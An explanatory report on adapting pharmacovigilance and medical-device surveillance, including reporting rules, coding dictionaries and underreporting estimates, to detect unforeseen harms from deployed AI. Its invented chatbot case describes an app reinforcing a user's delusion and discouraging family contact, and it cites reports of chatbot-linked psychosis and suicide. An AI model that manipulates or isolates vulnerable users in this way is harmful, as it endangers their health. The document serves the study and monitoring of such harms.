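# Drug and Medical-Device Safety Surveillance as Models for Finding Unforeseen Harms from Deployed AI

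## How harms are found after a product is on sale

Testing before a drug or medical device goes on sale finds the common harms but misses many that are rare, slow to appear or unusual. Post-market surveillance monitors a product's safety once people are using it. For medicines and vaccines it is called pharmacovigilance, which the World Health Organization (WHO), in *Regulation and Prequalification*, defines as the science and activities of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing adverse effects and other problems. Regulators have run organised schemes for drugs since the 1960s, and makers of medical devices such as pacemakers and hip implants have similar duties.

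Artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach the public much as drugs and medical devices do. A developer tests a system and releases it, and then a very large number of people use it for things the testers never tried. Lawmakers have already borrowed methods from drug and device regulation. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act, which requires some developers to monitor their systems in use. It is harder to say whether these methods can find AI harms that nobody foresaw, and the answer depends on how they work for drugs and devices.

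### What a trial can miss

Companies test new medicines in clinical trials before selling them. These trials follow a relatively small number of selected people for a short time, and WHO warns that some side effects emerge only after long use in a mixed population that includes people with other diseases. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) reports that trials usually have at most about 3,000 participants and tend to leave out younger and older patients, people with several illnesses and people on other drugs.

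A trial's size alone limits how rare a harm it can reliably detect. If a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, one person is unharmed with probability 1 − p, and all n people in the trial are unharmed with probability (1 − p)^n. If we call a trial with no cases surprising when its probability is below 5%, the largest p for which that result would not be surprising satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

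Under the rule of three, when nobody among n people suffers a harm, its true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

A trial of 3,000 people with no case of liver failure cannot exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. If a million people go on to take the drug, that rate could mean 1,000 cases. A trial of this size will usually miss rarer harms. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, it will show no case about 74% of the time. Only people who received the drug count in these calculations, so if half of the 3,000 volunteers took a placebo, the trial cannot exclude a rate of 1 in 500.

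Even that is generous, because the rule assumes that investigators would recognise a case if they had one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking, of any claim that a trial saw no serious harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size. If a middle-aged volunteer has a heart attack, researchers may be unable to tell whether the product caused it, since some volunteers would have had one anyway. An event's background rate is how often it would occur among the same people without the product. The higher that rate, the more people a trial needs before a few extra cases stand out.

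The rule is also used when a reaction comes to light only after approval and the company must state how frequent it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance tells companies to use 3/n from the trials and advises against using the rate at which reports arrive. Paradoxically, a reaction that was not seen in any trial can then look more frequent on the label than it really is. But a count of reports has no reliable denominator (the number of people or hours of exposure needed to turn the count into a rate), and an unknown share of cases is never reported.

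### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Doctors warned each other about drugs long before there was an organised system for doing so. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) starts its history in 1848, when a girl named Hannah Greener died after receiving chloroform in the north of England. After more deaths, *The Lancet* set up a commission, which urged doctors in Britain and its colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia. The harm caused by thalidomide later turned such appeals into a permanent system.

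The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that it was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe. It caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, in more than 10,000 children. The embryo is vulnerable between roughly day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, and exposure outside that window appears to do no damage. Mice, the traditional animals for screening drugs, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or primates. Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), did not approve the drug in the United States because she doubted its safety, partly because of reports of nerve damage in adult patients.

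In 1961, the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified thalidomide as the cause of the malformations. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reports that two colleagues had described a new type of malformation in 1960, and that doctors in many places noticed more of it in 1961. In Hamburg it affected 0.17% of newborns, while other malformations had not increased. McBride's letter to *The Lancet* reported malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a usual rate of 1.5%. Hill (2024), in *Widukind Lenz.jpg*, dates the letter to 16 December 1961, the month after thalidomide left the British market.

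In his letter, McBride named a drug and a harm and gave a comparison, which is enough to justify further investigation. Fornasier and colleagues hold that the letter already contained everything needed to establish cause and effect, but that seems too strong for one doctor's observations.

Thalidomide's harm was statistically easy to detect, but recognizing it still took about four years from the drug's release. The limb defects were so unusual that a doctor who saw two or three in a year knew something was wrong, and the drug harmed a large share of the embryos exposed at the critical time. If it had instead raised the rate of some common complaint by a tenth, no individual doctor would have had a reason to write to a journal.

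Governments responded with tighter testing and organised reporting. In 1962 the United States began to require evidence that a drug was effective, as well as safe, before it went on sale. In 1964 Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, which accepted reports without proof. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) describes the scheme in *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* (2014) as an early warning system built on voluntary reports of suspicions.

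In 1968, ten countries joined the new WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring, which now has more than 170 members. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that countries pool their data because a pattern of harm may be invisible in any one country's data. A reaction that affects one user in 100,000 might produce a single puzzling case in a small country but several dozen cases worldwide.

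### From a report to a decision

All these schemes handle reports in broadly the same sequence. The European version is a good example because the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, has written down each step. A nurse might, for instance, report liver failure in a patient who began a new drug three weeks earlier.

The liver failure is an adverse event, meaning something harmful that followed use of the product, whether or not the product caused it. The nurse's message is a spontaneous report, meaning one that is unsolicited and doesn't come from a study. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), a spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction to the drug unless the nurse says the drug was not responsible. It counts even if the nurse offers no view on the cause.

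Next, drug safety staff code the case using a common dictionary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). One reporter may write "liver failure", another "hepatic failure", and a third may describe jaundice and confusion. A search will undercount these cases unless they are coded under related terms. Staff also have to remove duplicates, since a nurse, a pharmacist and the manufacturer may all report the same patient.

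Reviewers then look for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new link between a product and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and is strong enough to justify investigation. It may come from reading a few striking cases or from disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event appears in reports on one drug and in reports on other drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) allows reviewers to use judgement, since some statistical flags need no follow-up and some drug-event combinations need it even without a flag.

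A signal then goes through validation, which checks whether there is enough evidence to continue, and confirmation, in which a designated expert or member state has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug safety committee should examine it. "Confirmed" means only that the signal deserves the committee's attention. The European Medicines Agency states that confirmation does not imply a causal relationship.

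At the assessment stage, assessors consider whether the drug caused the harm. For the liver cases, they would check whether the timing fits, whether higher doses go with more harm, whether a biological mechanism is plausible and whether the patients had another likely cause. They would also check whether the harm stopped when patients stopped the drug (dechallenge) and returned when they restarted it (rechallenge). The company normally has two months to supply data and the committee has two more to assess it, with further rounds if needed. The process is faster for issues that could seriously change the balance of risk and benefit, which the company must report within three working days.

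Finally, the committee may recommend a changed label, a letter to doctors, a new study, an inspection or a formal review of the drug's authorisation, or it may decide that routine monitoring is enough. The rules on companies' role in detection have changed since 2017. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* records that a 2025 regulation ended a pilot scheme for companies and that the agency would update the guideline to match.

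Finding unforeseen harms from drugs still depends heavily on people noticing and reporting them, and on statistics calculated from those reports. Drug regulators add planned work, including risk management plans, periodic safety reports and studies after approval. Device surveillance also uses reports, but puts more weight on the manufacturer's planned duties. EU law requires a manufacturer to have a surveillance plan for its device and to gather data on it throughout its life, without waiting for complaints.

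### Why AI systems raise the same problem

The rule of three applies to software as well as drugs. If a developer checks 3,000 chatbot conversations and finds no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles ten million conversations a day could produce 10,000 dangerous answers a day. AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because each test costs little. A million test conversations with no dangerous answer would lower the limit to 3 in a million, or 30 a day on the same service.

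But the rule holds only if the test cases resemble a random sample of real use, and with AI they usually do not. Testers write prompts about the dangers they have thought of. A million prompts generated from the same few hundred ideas have the same gaps, but the calculation counts them as a million independent trials. Users ask the same product about taxes, chest pain, unfinished novels and suicidal thoughts, sometimes in one conversation that runs for weeks. A harm that builds up slowly over such a conversation will not show up in a test that grades one answer at a time.

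Medical AI has a narrower job, but testing before approval leaves gaps there too. Balendran and colleagues point out that many FDA-authorised AI devices lack validation at more than one site, and that prospective evaluation, in which researchers follow the system forward in use, is even rarer. They also list faults that testing before approval can miss, such as racial bias, unusually hard cases and spurious correlations, where a system relies on an accidental feature of its training data.

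### Algorithmovigilance

One proposal, algorithmovigilance, applies the drug model to health care algorithms almost unchanged. Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, set it out in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open* on a study of ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression. Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) shows that the word was already in use at a policy forum two years earlier. Embí (2024) defines it much as pharmacovigilance is usually defined, but with "adverse effects of algorithms in health care" in place of adverse effects of medicines. In Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), Embí argues that an algorithm's performance changes with the data, the setting and the people using it, so a beneficial tool can become harmful.

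Balendran and colleagues turned the idea into five practices, each with a counterpart in drug safety.

| Practice | For drugs | Proposal for AI in health care |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies in larger and more mixed populations; periodic safety reports | New tests on data from later dates, other hospitals and other clinical settings; periodic updates |
| Case reporting | Patients, clinicians and companies report suspected reactions | Anyone in contact with the system can report, with details of version, hardware and the events before the error |
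| Data standardisation | Common medical terms and message formats | Common terms for the data, the model and its evaluation |
| Causality assessment | Dechallenge and rechallenge; grades from "certain" to "unlikely" | Attempts to reproduce the error, then tests of each component's part in it |
| Telling users | Leaflets that list reactions by frequency and seriousness | A similar document for each AI system, and a public database of known harms |

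The article argues by analogy and does not test any of the five. In January 2026, the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) wrote that many organisations still lacked a workable way to use such ideas day to day. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint article, is more concrete about what a plan should specify before deployment, including baseline performance, alert thresholds, the people responsible and the conditions for withdrawing the system.

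The last row of the table may be the hardest to fill in. On a European drug label, "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 users, and nobody can tell from reports alone whether an AI harm falls in that range. The proposal also assumes a hospital setting, where there is a patient record and a clinician who might notice that something went wrong, but someone using a general chatbot at home has neither.

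The difficulty of defining a dose for AI could further weaken the analogy with drugs. When harm rises with a drug's dose, assessors treat this as evidence that the drug caused the harm. A chatbot's dose could be hours of use, number of messages or months of attachment, but some harms may depend on a single sentence at a bad moment.

AI systems also change while in use. Balendran and colleagues note that developers can update AI far more easily than companies can update a drug, although in 2024 regulators mostly approved medical AI in "locked" form. The European signal procedure can take five months from validation to recommendation, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. Reports about the old version may not apply to the new one, and splitting the reports by version leaves fewer cases in each group.

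A drug's label lists the conditions the drug is meant to treat, so regulators can recognise use outside the label and still count the harms that follow from it. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list of intended uses, which makes it difficult to define normal use or decide which groups of users to compare.

AI developers may have better usage records than drug companies. A drug company does not know when each patient took a tablet or how they felt afterwards, but a developer that runs its own model can log every prompt and answer. Those logs could supply the denominators that drug safety has always lacked for calculating rates of harm. However, Balendran and colleagues warn that automatic logs in hospitals may lack the clinical context of an error and be hard to interpret, and a chatbot's logs will rarely record what the user did afterwards. Outside researchers and regulators cannot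 read the logs unless the developer or the law gives them access. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer has no logs of that use.

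## Deciding what counts as a reportable event

A doctor who reports liver failure and a patient who complains of a bad taste have both described adverse events. Before anyone can count such reports, the people who receive them need rules for which ones qualify, which are urgent and what to call the harm. Drug regulators have detailed rules for this and device regulators have their own, but only parts of such a set exist for AI.

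### The four elements of a drug report

A drug company can submit a case to a regulator once it has a reporter, a patient, a suspected product and an event. The current rules are in EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, sets common technical standards for medicines.

Both the patient and the reporter must be "identifiable". A patient's age, sex or initials is enough, because the aim is only to establish that a specific person exists. Reporters can stay anonymous as long as the company knows that they are real. A report that "twenty patients had dizziness" does not qualify, because nobody could follow up those patients or check whether other reports describe the same people. A social media username alone does not qualify either.

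The four elements do not restrict the type of harm. Companies should also record misuse, overdose, off-label use and failure to work, even when nobody was harmed, although countries differ on whether each case must be reported individually. Some countries also want reports of near misses, such as a wrong prescription that a pharmacist caught in time, and do not require a patient for those reports.

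### Seriousness and expectedness

Two tests decide how quickly the company must act, and the first is whether the event is serious. An event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or involves a birth defect. "Life-threatening" means that the patient was at risk of death at the time. A mild reaction that might have been fatal in a more severe form does not count. The definition also covers any "important medical event" that, in medical judgement, might endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of the other outcomes. The guideline's examples include a patient becoming dependent on the drug, and convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay.

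An event is unexpected if the product's label does not list it, or if its nature or severity does not match the label's description. For example, a death from hepatitis is unexpected if the label lists hepatitis but does not warn of fatal cases. When in doubt, the company should treat the event as unexpected. Cases that are both serious and unexpected must reach the regulator within 15 calendar days after the company has all four elements. Staff also seek missing information on these cases first.

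The expectedness test quickly sorts new harms from known ones, but it only works if the product has a label listing its known harms. A general-purpose chatbot has no such regulator-approved list. Reviewers could follow the rule for doubtful cases and call every chatbot harm unexpected, but then the test would no longer separate new harms from known ones.

### From the patient's words to a code

Staff then code the event using MedDRA, the common dictionary. Its five levels run from very specific lowest-level terms to 27 broad classes, most of them organ systems (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025, *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*). Analysts mostly count events at the second most specific level, the preferred term, which Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) describes as a single medical concept.

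If a patient writes, "I felt queasy all morning after the second tablet," the coder looks for the lowest-level term closest to "queasy". Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* uses the same word as its example and gives "Nausea" as the preferred term. The broader categories above it are "Nausea and vomiting symptoms", "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms" and finally "Gastrointestinal disorders". The company also keeps the patient's own words and should not add inferences, so a coder who suspects early liver damage still codes nausea.

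### Separating the malfunction from the harm

A drug report mainly needs to describe what happened to the patient. A device report also needs to describe what happened to the device, because a pacemaker can fail without hurting anyone and a patient can die while a defibrillator works perfectly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, therefore uses seven groups of codes. In a guide to choosing them, IMDRF (2026) works through an example in which AI software for reading chest X-rays missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who ended up in intensive care.

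| Code group | Question | Codes in the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| A: device problem | What went wrong with the device? | False negative result |
| G: component | Which part was involved? | Computer software |
| E: signs and symptoms | What happened to the patient's health? | Pneumonia |
| F: health impact | What were the consequences? | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and treatment, disease progression, worsening of an existing condition |
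| B: type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Review of event logs; analysis of information from the hospital |
| C: findings | What did it find? | AI training or validation problem |
| D: conclusion | What was the root cause? | AI training or validation process |

With separate groups, an analyst can search for every false negative regardless of cause, or every training problem regardless of effect. The software in this example harmed the patient indirectly, by delaying treatment. Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events* reports that the British regulator considers indirect harm the most likely outcome when medical software goes wrong.

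The manufacturer in the example saw the problem only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions. That is probably the most useful fact in the case, but it appears only in the written description, not in any of the codes.

Every report should have at least one code from each group, but "insufficient information" is a valid code. A manufacturer that knows only the name of the device can still submit a fully coded report, and the regulator can tell that the manufacturer lacked the information and didn't just skip the field.

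One device rule makes unforeseen harms easier to miss. IMDRF tells coders not to select a health effect unless they can confirm that it is related to the device, whereas drug safety systems accept reports of events before anyone assesses the cause. Under the device rule, a manufacturer that doesn't believe its product can cause a certain harm has a reason to leave that harm out of the coded data.

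### Narrow and open criteria

Regulators who accept only reports of well-defined harms get reports that staff can compare and act on. Accepting reports of any kind may let them catch a harm that no one has defined yet, but it will also bring in many complaints that reveal nothing useful. This trade-off would be severe for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because complaints about wrong answers could make all other reports hard to find.

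A drug safety report must concern a real person and a particular product, but it can describe any event. This partly avoids the problem of deciding in advance which harms count. A list of reportable harms would have been much worse at detecting the harm from thalidomide, because nobody would have thought to include limb defects on a list for a sedative. How quickly a report is handled depends on how serious the event is and whether it was expected.

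What counts as a reportable event also depends on the system's purpose. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often need opposite designs. A regulator that wants to fine companies needs a definition precise enough to enforce. A system meant for learning often benefits from reports of near misses and odd cases, which people are less likely to send if a penalty might follow.

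The seriousness test can miss minor harms that affect many people, even when reporting is open to everyone. If an AI system makes a million people slightly more anxious or slightly worse at their jobs, each case may be too minor for anyone to report quickly, or at all.

### How a new harm disappears into old codes

Even an accepted report can be lost at the coding stage. When MedDRA has no term for an event, ICH (2013) tells the sender to use clinical judgement to pick the "best MedDRA approximation", and different people will pick different terms for the same event.

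Suppose a drug causes a syndrome that nobody has described, in which patients become restless, sleep badly and lose track of conversations. Forty doctors report it in one year. Coders file ten cases each under restlessness, insomnia, confusion and poor attention. If each term would otherwise get about 100 reports a year for this drug, each rises to about 110. If reports arrive independently, chance alone moves a count of 100 by about 10 (its square root), so none of the four increases looks unusual.

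The four terms together total 440 where 400 would be normal. Chance variation in that total is about 20, so combining the terms raises the excess from one standard deviation to two, and a reviewer might notice it. If the syndrome had had its own term, the count would have risen from zero to 40, which would have been hard to miss.

MedDRA's size makes it more likely that reports of one reaction will be scattered across several terms. Sharma (2021), in *Introduction to MedDRA*, counts more than 81,000 lowest-level terms. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2025) counts more than 25,000 preferred terms in one version, some for very similar concepts. CIOMS is mainly worried about drug labels that split one reaction into several entries, but the same splitting affects report counts.

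New terms are usually added after somebody has recognised the harm and asked for one. The MedDRA version released on 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19. O'Hare and colleagues, who work for the organisation that maintains MedDRA, report that the organisation added 68 in a special release that April, when the disease was already known worldwide. MedDRA normally has two releases a year. Device codes change once a year, and IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology* request form sets a deadline of 1 September for publication the following March. For the 2026 release, IMDRF received 380 change requests and accepted 128 changes (IMDRF, 2026). The release notes list 43 modified device-problem terms and no new ones (IMDRF, 2026).

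Until a term exists for a problem, a careful coder of device reports can choose "appropriate term/code not available". Emergo by UL, a consultancy, warns that such catch-all codes cover too many different issues for meaningful trend analysis. That is true of counts of these codes, but the reports themselves are a good place to look for new harms, because each one describes something a coder couldn't match to the list.

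Drug safety's main statistical remedy is to group terms. A Standardised MedDRA Query is a set of preferred terms that bear on one condition. Some queries have a narrow version, which returns mostly relevant cases, and a broad version, which finds more relevant cases but also more irrelevant ones. The FDA has its own queries, and *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) used 104 of the FDA's concepts to test software that builds such groups automatically. But the software still needs someone to enter a concept first. In the example above, an analyst would group restlessness with poor attention only after suspecting that they belonged together.

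That suspicion usually has to come from reading the reports' narratives. Under EMA's guideline, each narrative should be a complete "medical story", ideally told in the order the patient experienced it. A reviewer who reads ten narratives may notice that the insomnia patients were also restless and confused, even though the coded data separated them. Reading is slow and its results depend on the reviewer, but it can reveal a harm that was split across several codes.

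### Incidents and hazards in AI

The most widely shared definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

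The definition of an incident is usefully broad. It counts psychological harm as harm to health, and it includes misuse and use outside the intended purpose. The phrase "series of events" also covers small incidents that add up to a serious one. The wording for serious incidents follows the definition then proposed for the EU AI Act.

The OECD's definitions class near misses as hazards, but Wei and Heim count them as incidents. They found no consensus on the term "incident" as of July 2025. Two databases could therefore report different numbers of incidents from the same events.

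A bigger difference from drug safety is that the OECD counts harm as an incident only if the AI system led to it. If a man becomes delusional after weeks of talking to a chatbot, the harm is real but its cause is not yet known. Strictly, the case is not an incident until someone settles the cause, and "hazard" fits poorly because the harm has already happened. A reporting system for AI would do better to follow the drug rule and accept the case as an adverse event before the cause is known.

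The OECD's monitor collects and classifies media reports. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* covers suicide, homicide and psychosis among people who used chatbots for psychological support. According to the monitor's AI-generated explanation, the entry counts as an incident because the article reports actual harms and links them to chatbot use. That is weak evidence that chatbots caused the harms. A drug regulator would not accept the entry as a case, because it combines several people's cases without identifying any of them individually. It is still useful as a prompt to look for the individual cases.

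Researchers have also built many lists of AI harms, and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) reviews several. Weidinger and colleagues' list for language models includes discrimination, misinformation, malicious use and harms from human-computer interaction. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's list separates tangible from intangible harm and potential from realised harm. The 2025 paper derives its own taxonomy from 202 privacy and ethical incidents of 2023 and 2024. The taxonomy has 13 incident types across four stages of a system's life, and it records causes, responsible parties and impacts separately. The incidents came from a public repository, so facts known only inside companies are mostly missing.

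Several of these lists would split similar cases across categories, as MedDRA can. In Weidinger's list, malicious use describes what a person did, misinformation describes what the system produced, and discrimination describes what happened to someone. A scam that uses a false AI-generated message could go under either of the first two. The device codes avoid this problem by recording each kind of information separately, and AI reporting could copy that structure even where the individual codes don't fit.

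### Which product was it?

Medical devices carry a unique device identifier, a scannable code on the label or packaging. One part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the other gives production details such as the lot or serial number. Missing production details can stop an investigation. In another of IMDRF's examples, a catheter broke inside a patient and the manufacturer could not check its production history because nobody knew the lot number.

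Software can have an identifier too. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a change that affects the software's performance, safety or intended use requires a new model-level identifier, while a minor bug fix requires only a new production identifier. This system works when one manufacturer controls the product and releases it in numbered versions.

A chatbot's behaviour depends on more than its model version. The company that runs the application writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see, and can change it at any time. The model may also have tools, such as web search or email access, and a memory of earlier conversations, which differs for each user. So two people who open the same app on the same day may effectively be using different products.

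Recording all of this splits the reports into even smaller groups than sorting them by version alone. Four model versions in 50 applications, each with memory on or off, make 400 combinations, so 1,000 reports would average 2.5 per combination. The solution is probably to do as MedDRA does, recording the most specific level available and letting analysts combine reports into broader groups. They could start with all reports on one model, then check whether the harm is concentrated in one application or among people with memory switched on. They couldn't make those checks if the reports gave only the chatbot's brand name.

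### One chatbot report, coded

Consider an invented report from a woman whose brother used the chatbot in a budgeting app, which one company built on another company's model:

"My brother is 34 and lives with me. For six weeks he was up most nights talking to the app and hardly slept. He became sure it had chosen him to repair the banking system, and the hospital doctor called this a delusion. He was in hospital for nine days. He showed me some messages that said his family wouldn't understand."

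The table combines the drug and device fields with those needed to identify an AI product.

| Field | Entry | Can the sister supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Sister, with first-hand knowledge | Yes |
| Patient | Man, aged 34 | Yes |
| Event | Her account, kept word for word | Yes |
| Health effects (MedDRA) | Delusion; insomnia | Yes, in her own words; staff add the terms |
| Consequence | Nine days in hospital, so serious | Yes |
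| Expectedness | No label to check; treat as unexpected | No |
| OECD category | Incident only if the chatbot contributed | No |
| System behaviour | Apparently supported a false belief and discouraged contact with family | Partly; she saw only some messages |
| Device-problem code | No obvious match | No |
| Component | Computer software | Yes, but it adds little |
| Application | Name of the budgeting app | Yes |
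| Model and version | Unknown | No |
| System prompt | Unknown | No |
| Tools | Unknown | No, unless their use was visible |
| Memory | Unknown | Perhaps, from her brother's settings |
| Investigation, findings, root cause | Not yet available | No |

By drug standards, this is a valid, serious report. The device problem is the hardest field to code. One coder might choose "incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result", another "code not available", and a third might decide that the software worked as designed and choose "no apparent adverse event". If a hundred families sent in similar reports, coders could divide them among these three codes before anyone had counted them together.

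The sister can name the app but not the model behind it. The company that runs the app knows which model it requested, the system prompt and the tools. The model's developer may be the only one that knows which version answered on a given night, and neither company has the hospital record.

A conversation number that users could copy into a report would close much of this gap. It would work somewhat like a device's serial number. The sister would not need to understand it, and the companies could use it to look up the configuration without publishing their system prompts. They would have to keep their configuration records long enough, because a family dealing with a hospital admission may take months to report anything.

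## Collecting reports and estimating what is missing

The sister in the budgeting-app example did something unusual when she wrote in. Most people harmed by a drug or device never tell a regulator, and neither do most of the clinicians who treat them. A reporting database therefore holds a small and uneven sample of the harm that occurred. The sample depends largely on who is required to report, who is allowed to, and whether they recognise the harm.

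### Who reports drug and device harms

In the United States, drug companies are legally required to report reactions to the FDA, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report. For devices, the requirement extends beyond manufacturers to importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians and patients, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

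More than 95% of device reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after learning of it, or five working days for some high-risk events. The FDA therefore relies mostly on companies to report faults in their own devices, and those companies also choose the codes. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers often classify patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions.

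A large database can also count one event several times. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same failure, the FDA's device data will contain four records of it.

### One database for the FDA's reports

Until 2026, the FDA kept its adverse-event reports in seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. On 11 March 2026, according to RAPS, the agency launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS first covered drugs, biological medicines, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The FDA now publishes these reports in real time instead of quarterly. It also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions.

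Device reports were due to be added to AEMS by the end of May 2026, but that appears not to have happened on time. FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the download page for the device database MAUDE, still states that the data "will become available" in AEMS in 2026. The page lists about 1.4 million records for the current year, roughly half of 2025's total, so the FDA probably updated it around the middle of the year. Emergo by UL also says device reports have yet to be added. Anyone looking for harms from AI in medical devices should therefore still check MAUDE.

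The merger should make it easier to search across products, but it does nothing to recover reports that nobody sent.

### How much goes unreported

To estimate how many reactions go unreported, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on voluntary reports. They can monitor patients in a hospital or general practice, count the reactions, and check how many reached the reporting scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 43 such estimates from 37 studies. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

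Clinicians report serious reactions somewhat more often, but still fail to report most of them. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes an extreme case involving toxic epidermal necrolysis, an obviously serious reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national scheme received reports of only 4% of them.

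Scaling up the count to correct for underreporting is too uncertain to give a useful rate for a new harm, whose reporting rate nobody has measured. If 94% of cases go unreported, each report stands for about 17 cases (1 ÷ 0.06). At 82% it stands for between five and six, and at 98% it stands for 50. Sixty reports could therefore mean about 330 cases or 3,000, and half of the estimates in the review lie outside that range.

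*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* lists ignorance, lethargy, diffidence and fear among the reasons clinicians do not report adverse reactions. A doctor may believe that only severe reactions need reporting, never find the time, or worry about looking foolish for reporting a suspicion. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that an earlier review found that under-reporting was strongly linked to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

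Doctors are trained and have an established scheme to report to. Someone who uses a chatbot at home may not know that any scheme exists, and may not connect a lost job or a broken friendship with the chatbot. AI users are therefore unlikely to report a larger share of harms than doctors do.

Two incomplete lists of cases can give a better estimate of the total than one. Suppose hospitals know of 50 people who became delusional while using a certain chatbot, its developer has complaints about 200 such people, and 10 people are on both lists. The developer's list includes 10 of the hospitals' 50 cases, or one in five. If it also includes one in five of all cases, the total is 200 × 5 = 1,000, although the two lists together contain only 240 people.

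This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Families who complain to a developer may also be more likely to seek hospital care, which would inflate the overlap and make the estimated total too low. The lists must also have enough detail to match individual people, which is hard when reporters are anonymous.

### When publicity brings in reports

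The share of harms that people report also changes over time. After a news story or a lawsuit, people who had said nothing come forward, and some reinterpret old problems in light of the news. This is called stimulated reporting. If a product harms 1,000 people a year and 6% of them report it, a regulator gets 60 reports. If publicity raises the share to 24%, the regulator gets 240, although the product is no more dangerous.

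Lawsuits can have the same effect on devices. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes a single report on a surgical robot that covered about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some dating back to 2004. Reports can also jump when the rules change. The device maker Medtronic reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost an exemption from public reporting.

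Stimulated reports are often true, and they may include cases the scheme should have received years earlier. But they distort comparisons between products or years. This could be a constant problem for AI, because many of the available reports begin as news stories.

### The device reports that the public could not see

Medtronic's exemption was part of a larger FDA programme called Alternative Summary Reporting, which ran from 1997 to June 2019. The FDA started it because its reviewers were overloaded. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that about 15 reviewers received thousands of device reports each month, many of them almost identical. Under the programme, manufacturers could send the FDA periodic spreadsheets of certain known problems instead of filing a public report on each one. They still had to report deaths to the public database.

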